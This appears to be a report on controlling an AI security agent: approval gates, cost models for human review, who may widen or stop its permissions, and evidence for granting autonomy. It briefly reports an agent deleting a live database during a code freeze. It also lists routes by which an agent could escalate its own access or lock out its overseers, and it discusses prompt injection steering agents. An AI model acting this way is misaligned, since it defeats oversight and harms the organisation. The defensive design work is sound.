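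The blast radius of a mail deletion depends on the search that selects the messages. Mistakenly purging one suspected phishing message from one mailbox does little harm, but purging every message with "invoice" in the subject line could remove legitimate mail from thousands of mailboxes, permanently if there is no saved copy. The company can make removals easier to reverse by having the agent move messages into quarantine for 30 days. This still counts as a delete in the classes set out earlier, but if the company has tested the recovery and capped the number of messages, it can reasonably let the agent do routine removals without approval.

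Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database during a declared code freeze. The freeze instruction didn't stop the agent, but the owners limited the damage by restoring the data from a snapshot.

He calls reversibility the most important criterion. He also considers consequence, his term for the severity of harm, and three other criteria. The first is time, because approval isn't a real option if the decision can't wait for a competent person to review it. The second is whether an independent check exists, and the third is whether an attacker can shape what the machine reads, which is nearly always possible in a SOC.

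The sources disagree about whether isolating a host always needs a person's approval. *SENTINEL-RL* puts isolation in tier 3 and requires approval every time. Ghanem allows automatic isolation of a production host if automatic restoration exists, someone has tested it, and preset limits bound the consequences, and he requires approval otherwise. His rule seems better because it depends on facts about the particular host that the company can check.

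The company can let the agent isolate workstations on its own but require a person's approval before it releases them. If the agent isolates a workstation by mistake, an employee loses some time, but a mistaken release lets an intruder back onto the network. The agent might make that mistake because the intruder left persuasive text on the machine. Waiting for approval does little harm, since the machine is already contained.

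### What approval costs

Rule 5 bans the agent from isolating servers. Suppose the company is thinking about lifting the ban and wants to know where approval is worth the wait. All the values here are invented:

- 5% of the isolations the agent proposes are wrong.
- A wrong isolation costs $500 on a workstation and $50,000 on a server.
- Approval takes 12 minutes.
- Each minute of delay in a real intrusion costs $200.

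Without approval, the expected cost of a proposal is the error rate times the cost of an error. That is 0.05 × $500 = $25 for a workstation and 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500 for a server.

With approval, the company pays for delay whenever the intrusion is real, which is 95% of the time. This delay costs an average of 0.95 × 12 × $200 = $2,280 for any machine. That is the whole cost if the approver catches every error. If the approver catches only half, the errors that get through add $12.50 for a workstation and $1,250 for a server.

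| Average cost per proposal | Automatic | Approver catches every error | Approver catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | $25 | $2,280 | $2,292.50 |
| Server | $2,500 | $2,280 | $3,530 |

For workstations, automatic isolation is clearly cheaper than waiting for approval. At 60 isolations a quarter, approval would cost $136,800, compared with $1,500 for automatic action. Approval would be cheaper only if an analyst answered within eight seconds, which is too little time to review an intrusion.

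For servers, approval wins by $220 if the approver is perfect and loses by $1,030 if the approver catches half the errors. The general condition makes it easier to see why. Approval is worth it when

c × p × L > (1 − p) × t × d

where c is the share of errors the approver catches, p is the error rate, L is the cost of a wrong isolation, t is the approval time and d is the cost of a minute's delay. With the company's values, c has to exceed 91.2%. A faster approver can afford to be less accurate: if approval takes six minutes, catching 46% of the errors is enough.

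The result is also sensitive to the error rate. *SENTINEL-RL* reports a precision of 0.91 on recorded attacks, meaning that 9% of its positive verdicts were false alarms. If 9% of the isolation agent's proposals were wrong, automatic server isolation would cost $4,500 on average. Requiring approval would cost $4,434 even if the approver caught only half the errors, making it slightly cheaper again. A company that doesn't know its agent's error rate to within a few percentage points can't use this calculation to decide whether server isolation needs approval.

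The model leaves out the analyst's time and the chance that the approver rejects a correct isolation, which would let an intruder carry on. It also sets the cost of delay at $200 a minute for both kinds of machine, although an intruder on a server can probably do more damage. If delay cost $400 a minute on servers, approval would cost $4,560, which would be too expensive even with a perfect approver.

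More seriously, the calculation assumes that errors are accidental. An attacker who controls the agent through injected text chooses the target, so the wrong isolations would fall on the most expensive servers and the 5% figure would be useless. The company can use the calculation for ordinary mistakes, but for attacks it has to consider the worst case that the agent's limits allow.

### Building the gate

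An approval gate has to sit where the agent can't bypass it. Podala Narasimha puts it in the gateway between the agent and its tools. When a request needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows a human reviewer who or what made it, the reason, the exact arguments, and a preview of what would change.

For a server isolation, the approver might see something like this:

```
HELD REQUEST                          expires 14:32
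Action:    full isolation of server PAY-02
Runs:      payroll, next run today at 18:00
Trigger:   endpoint alert 48213, high severity
Evidence:  14:09  unknown program reads stored passwords
           14:11  same account signs in to two more servers
Undo:      release command, last tested 3 September
Agent's explanation: shown after you record a decision
```

The evidence lines should come straight from the logs, because a manipulated agent could write a convincing case for isolating the wrong server. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks that infrastructure controls can't remove. The approver also needs to see the exact arguments, because the agent might summarise a request as "isolate the payroll server" when the arguments are for a different machine.

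The line about payroll addresses the lack of business context that Priyesh Bansal described. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes first trying each containment action on a simulated copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server. It also proposes that the agent write a script to reverse every action it suggests. The paper reports no test of either feature.

Once the person approves, the gateway must run only what they saw. Podala Narasimha ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. If the agent changes PAY-02 to PAY-03 after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the request. The approval also expires, because evidence from 14:11 may be a poor reason to isolate a server at 17:00. A second identical request would still match the hash, so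 the gateway should mark each approval as used.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If unanswered requests are approved by default, an attacker only has to wait until the analysts are busy. The request should instead go to a second person, then lapse if that person doesn't answer either.

Ghanem recommends that people form a judgement before they see the machine's. An approval gate cannot fully do this, because the request itself shows which action the agent proposes, but hiding the agent's explanation until the approver has recorded a decision may still help. Reading the raw evidence takes longer, and each extra minute costs the company $190 on average under the values above. For a server, an extra minute is worth that cost if it raises the share of errors caught by at least 7.6 percentage points.

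### How many errors approvers catch

The server calculation depends on how many errors analysts miss, which SOC studies don't report. Mohsin and colleagues report that analysts checked everything at first, then stepped in less often as they came to trust the assistant. The paper presents this trust as well earned, but without a count of missed errors, it could equally be over-reliance, meaning that people accept the machine's answer without checking it properly.

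Approval fatigue is the related problem in which people approve requests by habit because there are so many. Podala Narasimha names it as a remaining risk of his design but doesn't measure it. Mohsin and colleagues cite the closest SOC figure, from a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. This is evidence of overload, but it doesn't measure how carefully the same analysts would read a request to isolate a server.

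Research on other kinds of work gives more reason to worry. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and novices stopped checking automated systems that were usually right. Training didn't prevent this, but people became more vigilant again when the system's reliability varied. In another study he cites, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A third found that people relied less blindly on a machine's suggestion when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. None of these experiments tested SOC analysts reviewing containment requests.

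Ghanem argues from this work that checking a sample of automatic actions afterwards would catch more errors than having a person approve every action when volume is high. He states this as fact in one part of the article, but it is an untested hypothesis, as he acknowledges in another part.

The isolation agent proposes only 60 isolations a quarter, so the difficulty in reviewing them is that errors are rare, not that volume is high. At a 5% error rate, three of the 60 would be wrong. If five analysts share the approvals, each would see a wrong proposal less than once a quarter on average. An analyst who has approved twenty good requests in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, and the company would need years of real errors to measure how many its analysts catch.

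Ghanem's answer is to plant errors. The company occasionally sends the gate false proposals and counts how many the analysts reject. The gateway is set to block these proposals even if an analyst approves them. If the analysts reject 18 out of 20, their rate is 90%, just short of the 91.2% that the server calculation requires. But with only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. A drill of this size is therefore too small to show that a gate is good enough, though it can expose a very bad one.

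Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own, which arrive with a plausible explanation from the system that made the mistake. Ghanem offers a way to measure the difference, which he calls the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P(escape) / (P(error) × P(miss))

P(escape) is the share of all proposals that are wrong and get past the approver, P(error) is the agent's error rate, and P(miss) is the share of planted errors that the approver misses. If the agent's mistakes and the approver's are unrelated, ρ is 1. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time and analysts miss 10% of planted errors, but a later review finds that they let through half of the agent's real errors, or 2.5% of all proposals. Then ρ = 0.025 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 5. The analysts are five times as likely to miss one of the agent's real errors as a planted one, so the drill alone would have made the gate look much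 safer than it is.

Ghanem's concern that two models with similar training tend to miss the same things also applies to the critic in *SENTINEL-RL*. A second language model may therefore add less protection than a fixed rule that compares the target with a list of servers.

### The dispute over automatic containment

One side wants a person to approve any action that affects anything outside the agent's own workspace. *SENTINEL-RL* takes this position in one of its two passages on the subject, arguing that language models will inevitably make things up. Podala Narasimha requires approval for direct changes to production systems but allows them automatically in development. He mainly argues that a rule can forbid actions known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, an analyst may know that a strange script on a server is that night's planned migration,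 even though the plan isn't recorded in any log.

The other side prefers that people decide in advance. Ghanem describes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person specifies what the machine may do at speed and within what bounds. Everything inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Actions outside it need approval, and the machine may not take any that can't wait for it. He argues that a company under pressure will eventually remove an approval step that is too slow, and that it is better off with limits it will keep.

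Both sides agree that the agent can read data without approval and that a person must approve irreversible actions. They disagree about actions that are reversible but disrupt someone's work, and the standard example is isolating a machine. Whether these actions need approval depends mostly on whether the limits on the agent keep the worst case tolerable.

The isolation agent's cap of five workstations an hour limits the damage from an attacker who has learned how to trigger isolations. In an eight-hour day, the attacker could isolate 40 workstations. At $500 each, that would cost $20,000, about the same as the delay from nine approvals. Without the cap, the attacker could isolate all 4,000 workstations, at a cost of $2 million. The case for automatic isolation therefore depends on the cap. If the company can't enforce it outside the model, it should require approval for workstations too.

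The same cap protects servers much less, because five wrong isolations an hour would cost $250,000. That worst case matters more than the $220 difference in the averages, and it is a good reason to keep a human approver, even one who may miss some errors.

With these invented values, the company could set the levels like this, using Ghanem's scale:

| Operation | Level |
|---|---|
| Search alerts, activity and sign-in logs | L4 |
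| Comment on the ticket | L4 |
| Isolate a workstation, up to five in any hour | L3 |
| Isolate more workstations, or any server | L2 |
| Release a workstation | L2 |

Sending isolation requests to the gate from the sixth workstation onward also shortens the delay that the cap caused in the earlier case of ransomware on 40 workstations. The agent isolates the first five by itself and requests approval for the other 35. An analyst who got 35 separate requests would soon stop reading them, so the gate should list the machines by name in a single request, and the approval should cover only those machines.

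At night, if the person on call needs 45 minutes to wake up, sign in and read the evidence, requiring approval to isolate a server costs $8,550 on average, more than three times the cost of automatic action. The company can pay for a night shift, or it can let the agent act alone at night on a short list of servers, provided that it has tested restoring them and that an outage of any of them would cost far less than $50,000.

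## Who may grant, widen, narrow and revoke permissions

Adding a server to the list the agent may isolate at night without human approval widens the agent's authority. A SOC manager who can't staff the night shift has a strong reason to add one, but if the agent isolates the payroll server by mistake, much of the disruption falls on the payroll team. The company should decide who can approve such changes before anyone requests one.

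### Seven decisions

Somebody has to request a permission change, approve it, and apply it by editing the rule at the enforcement point. People may later narrow the permission, revoke it, or restore it after a stop, and an auditor has to check what they did. One administrator with enough access could do all of this alone.

The invented company's identity team could run accounts and sign-in, and each system owner could be responsible for one system, such as payroll.

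| Decision | Who makes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request more access | Analyst on shift, SOC manager | Nobody approves their own request |
| Approve the request | Accountable owner | The system owner must agree if the agent gains power over their system, and the security chief if it may act on servers alone |
| Apply the change | Identity team | Exactly what the owner approved |
| Narrow a permission | Analyst on shift, SOC manager, accountable owner, security chief, or a system owner for their own system | Takes effect at once and notifies the accountable owner |
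| Revoke a permission or stop the agent | The same people, and the identity team | Only the SOC manager or security chief may stop every agent at once |
| Restore access | Accountable owner or a named deputy | Only up to the earlier limits |
| Audit | Auditor | Reads the records and changes nothing |

To narrow an agent's permission immediately, an analyst needs a control that doesn't depend on the identity team, such as a gateway switch that can lower limits but not raise them.

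Ghanem divides human oversight among an operator, who approves single actions, a supervisor, who watches the machine work, and an accountable owner, who sets policy and accepts the remaining risk. He wants people to make every change to an action envelope. In one passage the supervisor defines and tunes the envelope, and in another the accountable owner defines it. These passages are consistent if the owner sets the outer limits and the supervisor adjusts within them. For example, the owner might approve any hourly cap up to five. The SOC manager, as supervisor, could then lower the cap to two after a bad week and later restore it to five without a new approval.

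### Many may stop, few may widen

Six kinds of staff in the table can stop the agent, but none of them can widen its access without the accountable owner. Progent applies a similar rule to its policy changes.

The case for this asymmetry is that a wrong stop usually costs less than a wrong grant. If an analyst stops the isolation agent for a day without good reason, people have to isolate machines instead, and the 12-minute delay for each machine costs $2,280 on average under the earlier invented values. The agent isolates about two machines every three days, so the stop costs about $1,500. If 20 people could stop the agent and each did so wrongly once a year, the company would lose about $30,000 a year, which is less than the $50,000 cost of one wrongly isolated server.

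The rule needs a test for what counts as narrowing. Let P be the set of requests that the enforcement point will carry out at all, and Q the set that it will carry out without a person's approval. A change narrows the agent's access only if

P_new ⊆ P_old and Q_new ⊆ Q_old

An edit needs approval if it lets the agent do anything it couldn't do before, or do anything with less review. For example, an edit that bans the agent from finance workstations but raises its hourly cap from five to ten needs approval because of the higher cap.

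Some changes pass the test but still help an attacker. An intruder who controls an analyst's account could exempt one workstation, FIN-07, from isolation and then work from it. The agent would keep isolating other machines, so the exemption might go unnoticed for longer than if isolation stopped entirely. The company should therefore require a second person to approve any exemption of a named machine or account, even though the exemption narrows the agent's permission.

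A full stop can also leave an intrusion uncontained if an attacker chooses when it happens. Suppose an intruder stops the agent at night and the person on call needs 45 minutes to take over. At $200 a minute, the delay costs $9,000 for each machine the agent would have isolated, or $45,000 for the five it may isolate in an hour without approval. The $45,000 figure probably overstates the loss if all five machines belong to one intrusion, but it is far above the $1,500 average.

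If stopping an agent required approval, anyone who had hijacked it could keep using it until the approval came. It is safer to keep stops fast and make them hard to hide by paging a second person each time. Each stop should also send the agent's open alerts to an analyst. The company also needs an alarm for agents that go silent, because Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that features may "fail quietly" when the identities they rely on are missing.

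A stop shouldn't end on a timer, since that would return access to an agent that might still be compromised. The company can instead set a deadline for deciding whether to lift the stop. If the accountable owner hasn't answered within two hours, for instance, the decision passes to the deputy.

### Two people for one change

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, covers this division in two controls. Under one of them, AC-5 on separation of duties, an organisation identifies the duties that different people must hold and sets up access to match, so someone who wants to abuse the system needs an accomplice. The control also separates the people who administer access from those who administer audit functions. At the invented company, the identity team therefore shouldn't be able to edit the log of its own changes.

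CM-5 restricts who may change a system. An optional addition, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and implement selected changes. Both need the skill to tell whether a proposed change correctly implements the approved one. Suppose the owner lets the agent isolate file servers in the Leeds office, and an engineer writes a rule that matches every machine whose name begins with LDS, including the Leeds sign-in server. The second person could catch this mistake by testing the rule, but would miss it by reading only the request.

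If each of two reviewers catches half of the bad changes and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. They catch fewer if the second tends to trust the first. NIST suggests rotating the pairs, though its reason is to reduce collusion.

NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when protecting public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. The same concern about delay supports requiring two people to widen an agent's access but only one to stop it.

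### Agents that could change their own permissions

Permission limits don't help if the agent can edit its own rules. If any request the agent can make raises a limit, an attacker who steers the agent can have it make that request first and then do whatever the old limit prevented.

NIST describes a suitable restriction in AC-3(3), on mandatory access control. Under it, a user or program with access to information can't change the rules that govern access, pass its privileges to others or alter the security labels that the policy relies on. A company can easily forbid an agent to edit its own policy file, but an agent that manages accounts or roles may have indirect routes:

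- **Roles.** Microsoft lets administrators delegate the management of Defender roles through a permission called "Authorization". An agent that held it could add permissions to its own role.
- **Groups.** If membership of a group brings access, an agent that can edit the group can add itself.
- **Other accounts.** An agent that resets passwords could reset an administrator's and sign in as that person.
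- **Labels.** If the isolation agent could relabel a server as a workstation, rule 5 would no longer protect that server.
- **People who can stop it.** An agent that disables accounts could lock out its accountable owner, and the isolation agent could cut off the on-call analyst's workstation.

Exempting those people's accounts and machines from containment would give an intruder somewhere safe to operate. The company can instead require someone else's approval before an agent acts on them.

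Microsoft blocks some of these routes in Entra, its identity service. It doesn't allow an agent identity to hold the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role, or to join a group that can carry such roles. It also blocks several broad permissions, including full control of all user accounts, and administrators can't override that block.

Agents can still hold the AI Administrator role. *Ai Administrator* (2026), a tracked copy of Microsoft's documentation, says the role can manage the full lifecycle of agent identities, so an agent with it could perhaps manage its own identity. An agent can also be a Billing Administrator, one of eight roles that Microsoft lists as able to turn Security Copilot, its AI service for security teams, back on after a shutdown. Both possibilities are inferred from the lists of roles, so a company should test them before it relies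 on the blocks.

Microsoft lets agents request more access for themselves through access packages, which are bundles of rights that can include Entra roles. These requests are harmless if a person has to approve them, but a company that approves them automatically lets the agent widen its own access.

These blocks apply to Entra's dedicated agent identities. The invented company can't rely on them, because it registered its isolation agent as an ordinary application. A triage agent connected to an existing user account also needs care, because it inherits whatever that account can do.

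### Microsoft's arrangement

Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrator who handles an agent's credentials and settings, and "sponsor" for the person accountable for its purpose, who understands why the business needs the agent and decides whether to keep it. The sponsor is therefore closer to this section's accountable owner, although Microsoft's sponsors request access, whereas the invented company's accountable owner approves it.

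| Microsoft role | Can stop | Can restart | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Its own agents | No | Changes the sponsors, requests access for the agent |
| Owner | Its own agents | Yes | Manages credentials and settings, adds owners and sponsors |
| Agent ID Administrator | Any agent identity | Yes | Creates agent identities |
| Security Administrator | The triage agent | Yes | Chooses that agent's identity, manages Defender roles |
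| Security Copilot owner or contributor | Security Copilot agents | Yes | Edits an agent's settings, including its identity |

The sponsor's row now follows the asymmetric rule because Microsoft recently edited its documentation. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks these edits, records that the text used to let sponsors both enable and disable agents. The 4 September version removed "enabling" and told sponsors to ask an owner or administrator for help if an agent is disabled by mistake. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) shows a matching edit on the same day. The edits don't show whether the product itself changed.

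Every agent identity must have a sponsor, but owners are optional. If an agent has no owner, a sponsor who stops it by mistake at night has to find an administrator. A company should name at least two individual owners for any agent it depends on, since Microsoft doesn't accept a group as an owner.

Agents built by Microsoft's partners also need a Global Administrator's consent before they can use data from Microsoft's security products, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. The guide advises keeping that role for emergencies, so the customer has to use its most powerful role for a routine approval. Security Copilot owners and contributors then complete the setup and choose the account the agent runs under. They can change the account later, and the guide doesn't mention needing a second consent to do so. A Global Administrator might therefore approve an agent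 that later runs under an account with much more access.

The roles overlap in other places too:

- Microsoft lets an Agent ID Developer, an Agent ID Administrator or an AI Administrator create agent identities.
- A Cloud Application Administrator can manage agent identities as well as an Agent ID Administrator can.
- The triage agent's own documentation reserves its settings for the Security Administrator, but the general guide says contributors can edit Security Copilot agents. A company should try this with a contributor's account.
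- One Security Administrator can set up the triage agent, choose its identity and change the Defender roles that define its access, so the product won't separate these duties unless the company assigns them to different people.

A role can also grant more access than its description states. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that holders of that role could take over application accounts unrelated to agents. Microsoft has since patched the flaw (The Hacker News, 2026).

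The triage agent departs from the asymmetric rule because an analyst on shift can't pause it. Microsoft reserves that for the Security Administrator. The company could get around this by making the shift team a sponsor group, since sponsors can disable the agent's identity. Each member could then also delete the identity, though an owner could recover it. The company would still need to record one named person who is accountable for the agent.

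The second departure is that an analyst with the same permissions as the agent can use feedback to teach it how to classify similar phishing alerts, but only a Security Administrator can reject the lesson. An intruder using an analyst's account might teach the agent to treat a certain kind of email as harmless, and the other analysts couldn't remove the lesson. The product runs basic safety checks on feedback, but the company should have a second person review each lesson, because lessons can change which alerts the agent closes.

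### Should the people who monitor an agent hold its permissions?

Microsoft advises that the group monitoring the triage agent have "equal or higher permissions". This makes sense for read permissions, because a reviewer who can't open an email that the agent judged harmless can't tell whether the verdict was right and has to rely on the agent's explanation.

Requiring the people who monitor an agent to hold its permissions makes less sense when those permissions allow actions. If everyone who monitored the isolation agent needed its permissions, each of them could isolate machines, and so could an intruder who stole any of their accounts. The product nevertheless requires anyone viewing the triage agent's results to have at least the agent's permissions. These include managing alerts, so an auditor who only wants to check the agent's verdicts must also be able to close alerts. The company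 could instead give the auditor an exported copy of the results and the evidence behind them.

Giving analysts the same read access as the agent they monitor exposes sensitive data to more people. If ten analysts monitor an agent that reads employees' email, all ten can open that email. Narrowing what the agent can read therefore also reduces what the analysts need to see.

### The SOC, the identity team or the system owner

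The company still has to decide whose judgement prevails when the SOC and the payroll team disagree. The SOC understands the attack and can act quickly, but managers judge it mainly on how fast it contains intrusions, while other departments are affected by the outages. The earlier formula for when approval is worthwhile compares the harm from delay with the harm from a wrong isolation. The SOC notices the first and the payroll team notices the second, so each has a reason to misjudge the harm it doesn't see.

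A central identity team can apply one standard to every agent and already controls the credentials. But it is poorly placed to judge whether an alert justifies isolating a server, and a SOC that needs a permission changed during an attack would have to wait in the team's queue.

System owners know things the other two may not, such as when payroll runs. NIST similarly warns in CM-5(5) that developers may not know which business processes depend on a system. Malik and colleagues saw policies change faster when tool owners wrote the rules, which also favours giving authority to the teams closest to the systems. But an owner who worries only about outages could refuse every request, and an attack that crosses ten systems might need answers from ten owners.

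Ghanem requires the accountable owner to be organisationally independent of the team that builds or operates the models, which would rule out the SOC manager. The invented company could appoint a deputy security chief who doesn't run shifts and give them the final decision. System owners could veto actions the agent takes alone on their systems, but only in advance. If the payroll owner vetoes automatic isolation, the agent can still request approval through the gate. The identity team could refuse only changes that it couldn't enforce or that broke a standing rule.

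No study among the sources compares these arrangements, so this is a judgement about incentives. A firm with four security staff may have nobody independent to appoint, and could ask its head of finance or IT to approve requests to widen permissions instead.

### Nights and emergencies

An analyst working alone at night can stop the agent without help, but needs an approver to widen its access, and the approver may be asleep. The company can shorten the wait by agreeing on an emergency permission in advance.

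Suppose ransomware is spreading and the approval gate can't keep up. The analyst and the SOC manager on call can together switch on a higher cap that the accountable owner has already approved, which lets the agent isolate 40 workstations an hour for up to four hours. If the agent is wrong every time, it could isolate 160 workstations, at a cost of $80,000. Capping the whole emergency at 40 workstations would limit the loss to $20,000 and still cover the attack described earlier. The agent must not be able to declare the emergency, and a count of alerts should not trigger it either, because an intruder could set off alerts deliberately.

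NIST accepts that creating an emergency account may bypass the normal authorisation process, but AC-2(2) requires the system to remove or disable the account after a set time. The emergency permission should end the same way. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from accounts of last resort, which remain available for events such as a network failure. The company also needs an account of last resort, so that a person can still stop the agent if it has isolated the sign-in server. Someone should test this account regularly, and each use should set off an alarm, because anyone who steals it can also stop the agent.

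### Outside providers and owners who leave

Many companies pay an outside provider to watch their alerts at night. NIST control AC-6(6) prohibits privileged access by people outside the organisation. NIST counts contractors as insiders if the organisation treats them as equivalent to employees, so a company can name individual staff at the provider and vet them as it would its own. The company shouldn't give the provider a shared account, because it couldn't tell who had changed a permission.

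The asymmetric rule works well here. The provider may narrow or stop the agent and may request more access, while the customer keeps the power to approve and restore. Microsoft accepts guest users as sponsors, which suits this arrangement. It also accepts them as owners, but an owner can restart the agent, manage its credentials and appoint more owners. If the provider also supplies the agent, the contract should prevent the provider from adding tools or permissions for all its customers without asking each of them.

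A provider who stops the agent by mistake at 3 a.m. can't restart it, so the customer must either keep someone on call or accept slower containment until morning.

When an agent's sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft automatically transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. This ensures the agent always has a sponsor, but the manager may never have heard of the agent, and after several departures one executive could be responsible for dozens of them. If a sponsor only changes jobs within the organisation, Microsoft can automatically email the manager and the other sponsors, but somebody has to act on those emails.

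The invented company could let a deputy renew the agent's permissions for 30 days after the accountable owner leaves, but forbid widening them until it appoints a successor. If nobody takes over within those 30 days, the agent would need approval for every isolation. A departing technical owner may know the agent's secret, so the identity team should replace the secret on that person's last day.

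## Widening and narrowing permissions on evidence

A deputy who renews the isolation agent's permissions, or an owner who considers widening them, needs evidence of how the agent behaves. Suppose the invented company at first had an analyst approve every isolation. In its first quarter the agent proposed 60 isolations, all of workstations, and nobody has found a mistake among them. The SOC manager now wants the agent to isolate workstations without approval, up to the cap of five an hour.

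### The tuning cycle

A routine change can go through six steps:

1. The SOC observes the agent under its present rules and records every proposal, including the ones analysts reject.
2. The SOC manager proposes one change, in the exact wording of the rule, and writes down which result would reverse it.
3. The gateway tests the new rule without effect. The old rule still decides each request, and the gateway logs what the new one would have decided.
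4. If the accountable owner approves, the identity team applies the new rule to a small group of machines.
5. The SOC compares that group with the rest.
6. The owner extends the change to all workstations, or the identity team restores the old rule.

The third step might show that two of the 60 "workstations" run software that a whole department uses. This step also works for a narrower rule, where the log lists the requests that the rule would have blocked. It can't show what the agent would have done next, because the agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one.

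For the fourth step, the company could pick 400 of its 4,000 workstations and expect about six isolations there in a quarter. That is too few to estimate the error rate well, because even if the agent were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no error in six isolations would be 74%. The company would be much more likely to detect a broken rule. If half the isolations were wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error in six would be 98%. The company could also learn quickly whether containment has become faster, since every isolation provides a time to compare. The IT department's own machines are a convenient first group but a poor sample, because administrators run scripts that look like attacks.

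In July 2024, the endpoint security company CrowdStrike sent a new detection file to Windows machines around the world at once, without sending it to a small group first. The file triggered a fault in software already running on them, and about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started, so IT staff had to repair them by hand. Customers could already choose to stay a version behind on CrowdStrike's software, but not on its detection files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited for them to report back, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged release and more testing for detection files, and customers can control when they receive them.

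Reversing a permission change has the same limit as withdrawing that file. Restoring the old rule stops further isolations, but somebody still has to release the machines the agent isolated under the new one.

An analyst who narrows a permission in an emergency skips the tests. Routine narrowing should still go through them, because an agent that loses access to a log may keep making decisions with less evidence.

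### Signals and how they mislead

Wrong actions are the most direct signal, but somebody has to notice them. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will call the help desk, but nobody will call about an intruder the agent left alone. If the company counts only wrong isolations, an agent that isolates fewer machines will look better. The SOC should therefore also check a sample of alerts where the agent took no action.

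Analyst overrides are available sooner than confirmed errors. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for agents on Amazon's cloud, uses overrides to cap an agent's safety score. If operators reject 30% of its proposals, the score can't exceed 70 out of 100. However, a low rejection rate may come from a good agent or from tired analysts, and the cap is the same in either case. A sudden rise in rejections may only mean that a stricter analyst has joined the shift.

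Refused requests can mean that a permission is too narrow for the work. They can also come from injected text or, as Malik and colleagues found, from a model that hallucinates tools it doesn't have. The company shouldn't widen a permission just because the agent's requests keep being refused, since an attacker who steers the agent could cause those refusals deliberately. A drop in refusals can also be misleading. The gateway in AWS's design hides the tools that an agent's current level forbids, so the agent rarely requests them, and refusals would fall even if the model itself hadn't improved.

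Planted test alerts show how the agent handles cases with a known answer. AWS proposes mixing a small share of them into live traffic and keeping the results out of the ordinary performance figures. Its check compares the agent's tool calls and their order with what was expected, and looks for forbidden tools. This is more reliable than judging the agent's written explanation, but requiring a strict order would fail an agent that used a different valid sequence. The isolation agent might also handle planted alerts better than real ones if the planted alerts all follow the same few patterns. Planted alerts should point to spare machines, because a correct response isolates the target.

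### Removing unused permissions

A permission that the agent never uses adds to the blast radius without helping the work. But one quarter without use is weak evidence that nobody needs the permission. If the need arises at random once a year on average, there is a 78% chance of no use in a given quarter and a 37% chance of no use in a whole year.

Suppose the logs show that in the past 90 days the agent hasn't looked up which other machines hold the same file. The SOC should ask which event the permission is for. If nobody can name one, the gateway can refuse the operation for another quarter while the identity team keeps the rule's text. An analyst reviews any refusal in that time, and the owner can restore the rule. If there are no refusals, the identity team deletes the rule. Permissions for rare emergencies need a drill instead, and a successful drill counts as a use.

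Frequent use doesn't prove need either. The agent in Patel's account used its access to payroll data, so a clean-up that removed only unused permissions would have left that access in place. Someone has to compare a sample of the agent's reads with the alerts it was investigating.

The company can also use the same logs to find permissions it could tighten. If the agent has never read more than three days of a machine's activity, the company could shorten the seven-day window in rule 1. This would expose slightly less data, but the agent would not have the older records when investigating a slow intrusion that required them.

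### What 60 clean isolations prove

Let p be the chance that a proposed isolation is wrong. If the proposals are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 isolations this gives 4.9%. The quick approximation is 3/n.

| Isolations without an error | Time the agent needs for them | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
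|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 weeks | 15.3% |
| 50 | 11 weeks | 5.8% |
| 60 | One quarter | 4.9% |
| 299 | Five quarters | 1.0% |

An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would still have a 30% chance of getting through a quarter without errors. One error in the first 60 isolations raises the upper bound on the error rate to 7.7%, and the company would then need about 470 isolations with no second error to get below 1%. These bounds assume that the SOC finds every mistake. If it finds only half of them, the bound after a quarter with no detected errors is 9.7%.

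Planted alerts can enlarge the sample. With 239 of them, the agent would reach 299 cases in one quarter, but the 1% bound would apply to real alerts only if the planted ones were as hard and as varied as the real ones.

Whether one clean quarter justifies more autonomy depends on what the agent would do with it. With the costs in the earlier calculation, requiring approval for a workstation is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 80% of the time. The upper bound on its error rate is 4.9%, so the SOC manager has a good case for removing the approval requirement for workstations, provided that the hourly cap holds.

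For servers the threshold is 4.6%, even with an approver who catches every error. All 60 isolations were of workstations, so although four more clean ones would bring the bound below this threshold, they wouldn't justify including servers. If the agent proposed three server isolations a quarter, it would take more than five years to reach 64, and by then a change to the model or network would probably have made the early ones irrelevant.

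Published schemes require less evidence. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) describes four levels, from "Intern", which only reads and reports, to "Principal", which acts alone within its domain. An agent can move from "Junior", where people approve every action, to "Senior", where people are notified afterwards, after four weeks with accuracy above 95%. The isolation agent makes about 18 proposals in that time. One error would put its accuracy at 94%, so it would have to make no errors, and an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would have a 15% chance of doing that. The top level requires eight weeks with accuracy above 99%. With only 37 isolations in eight weeks, even a perfect record leaves an upper bound of 7.8% on the agent's error rate.

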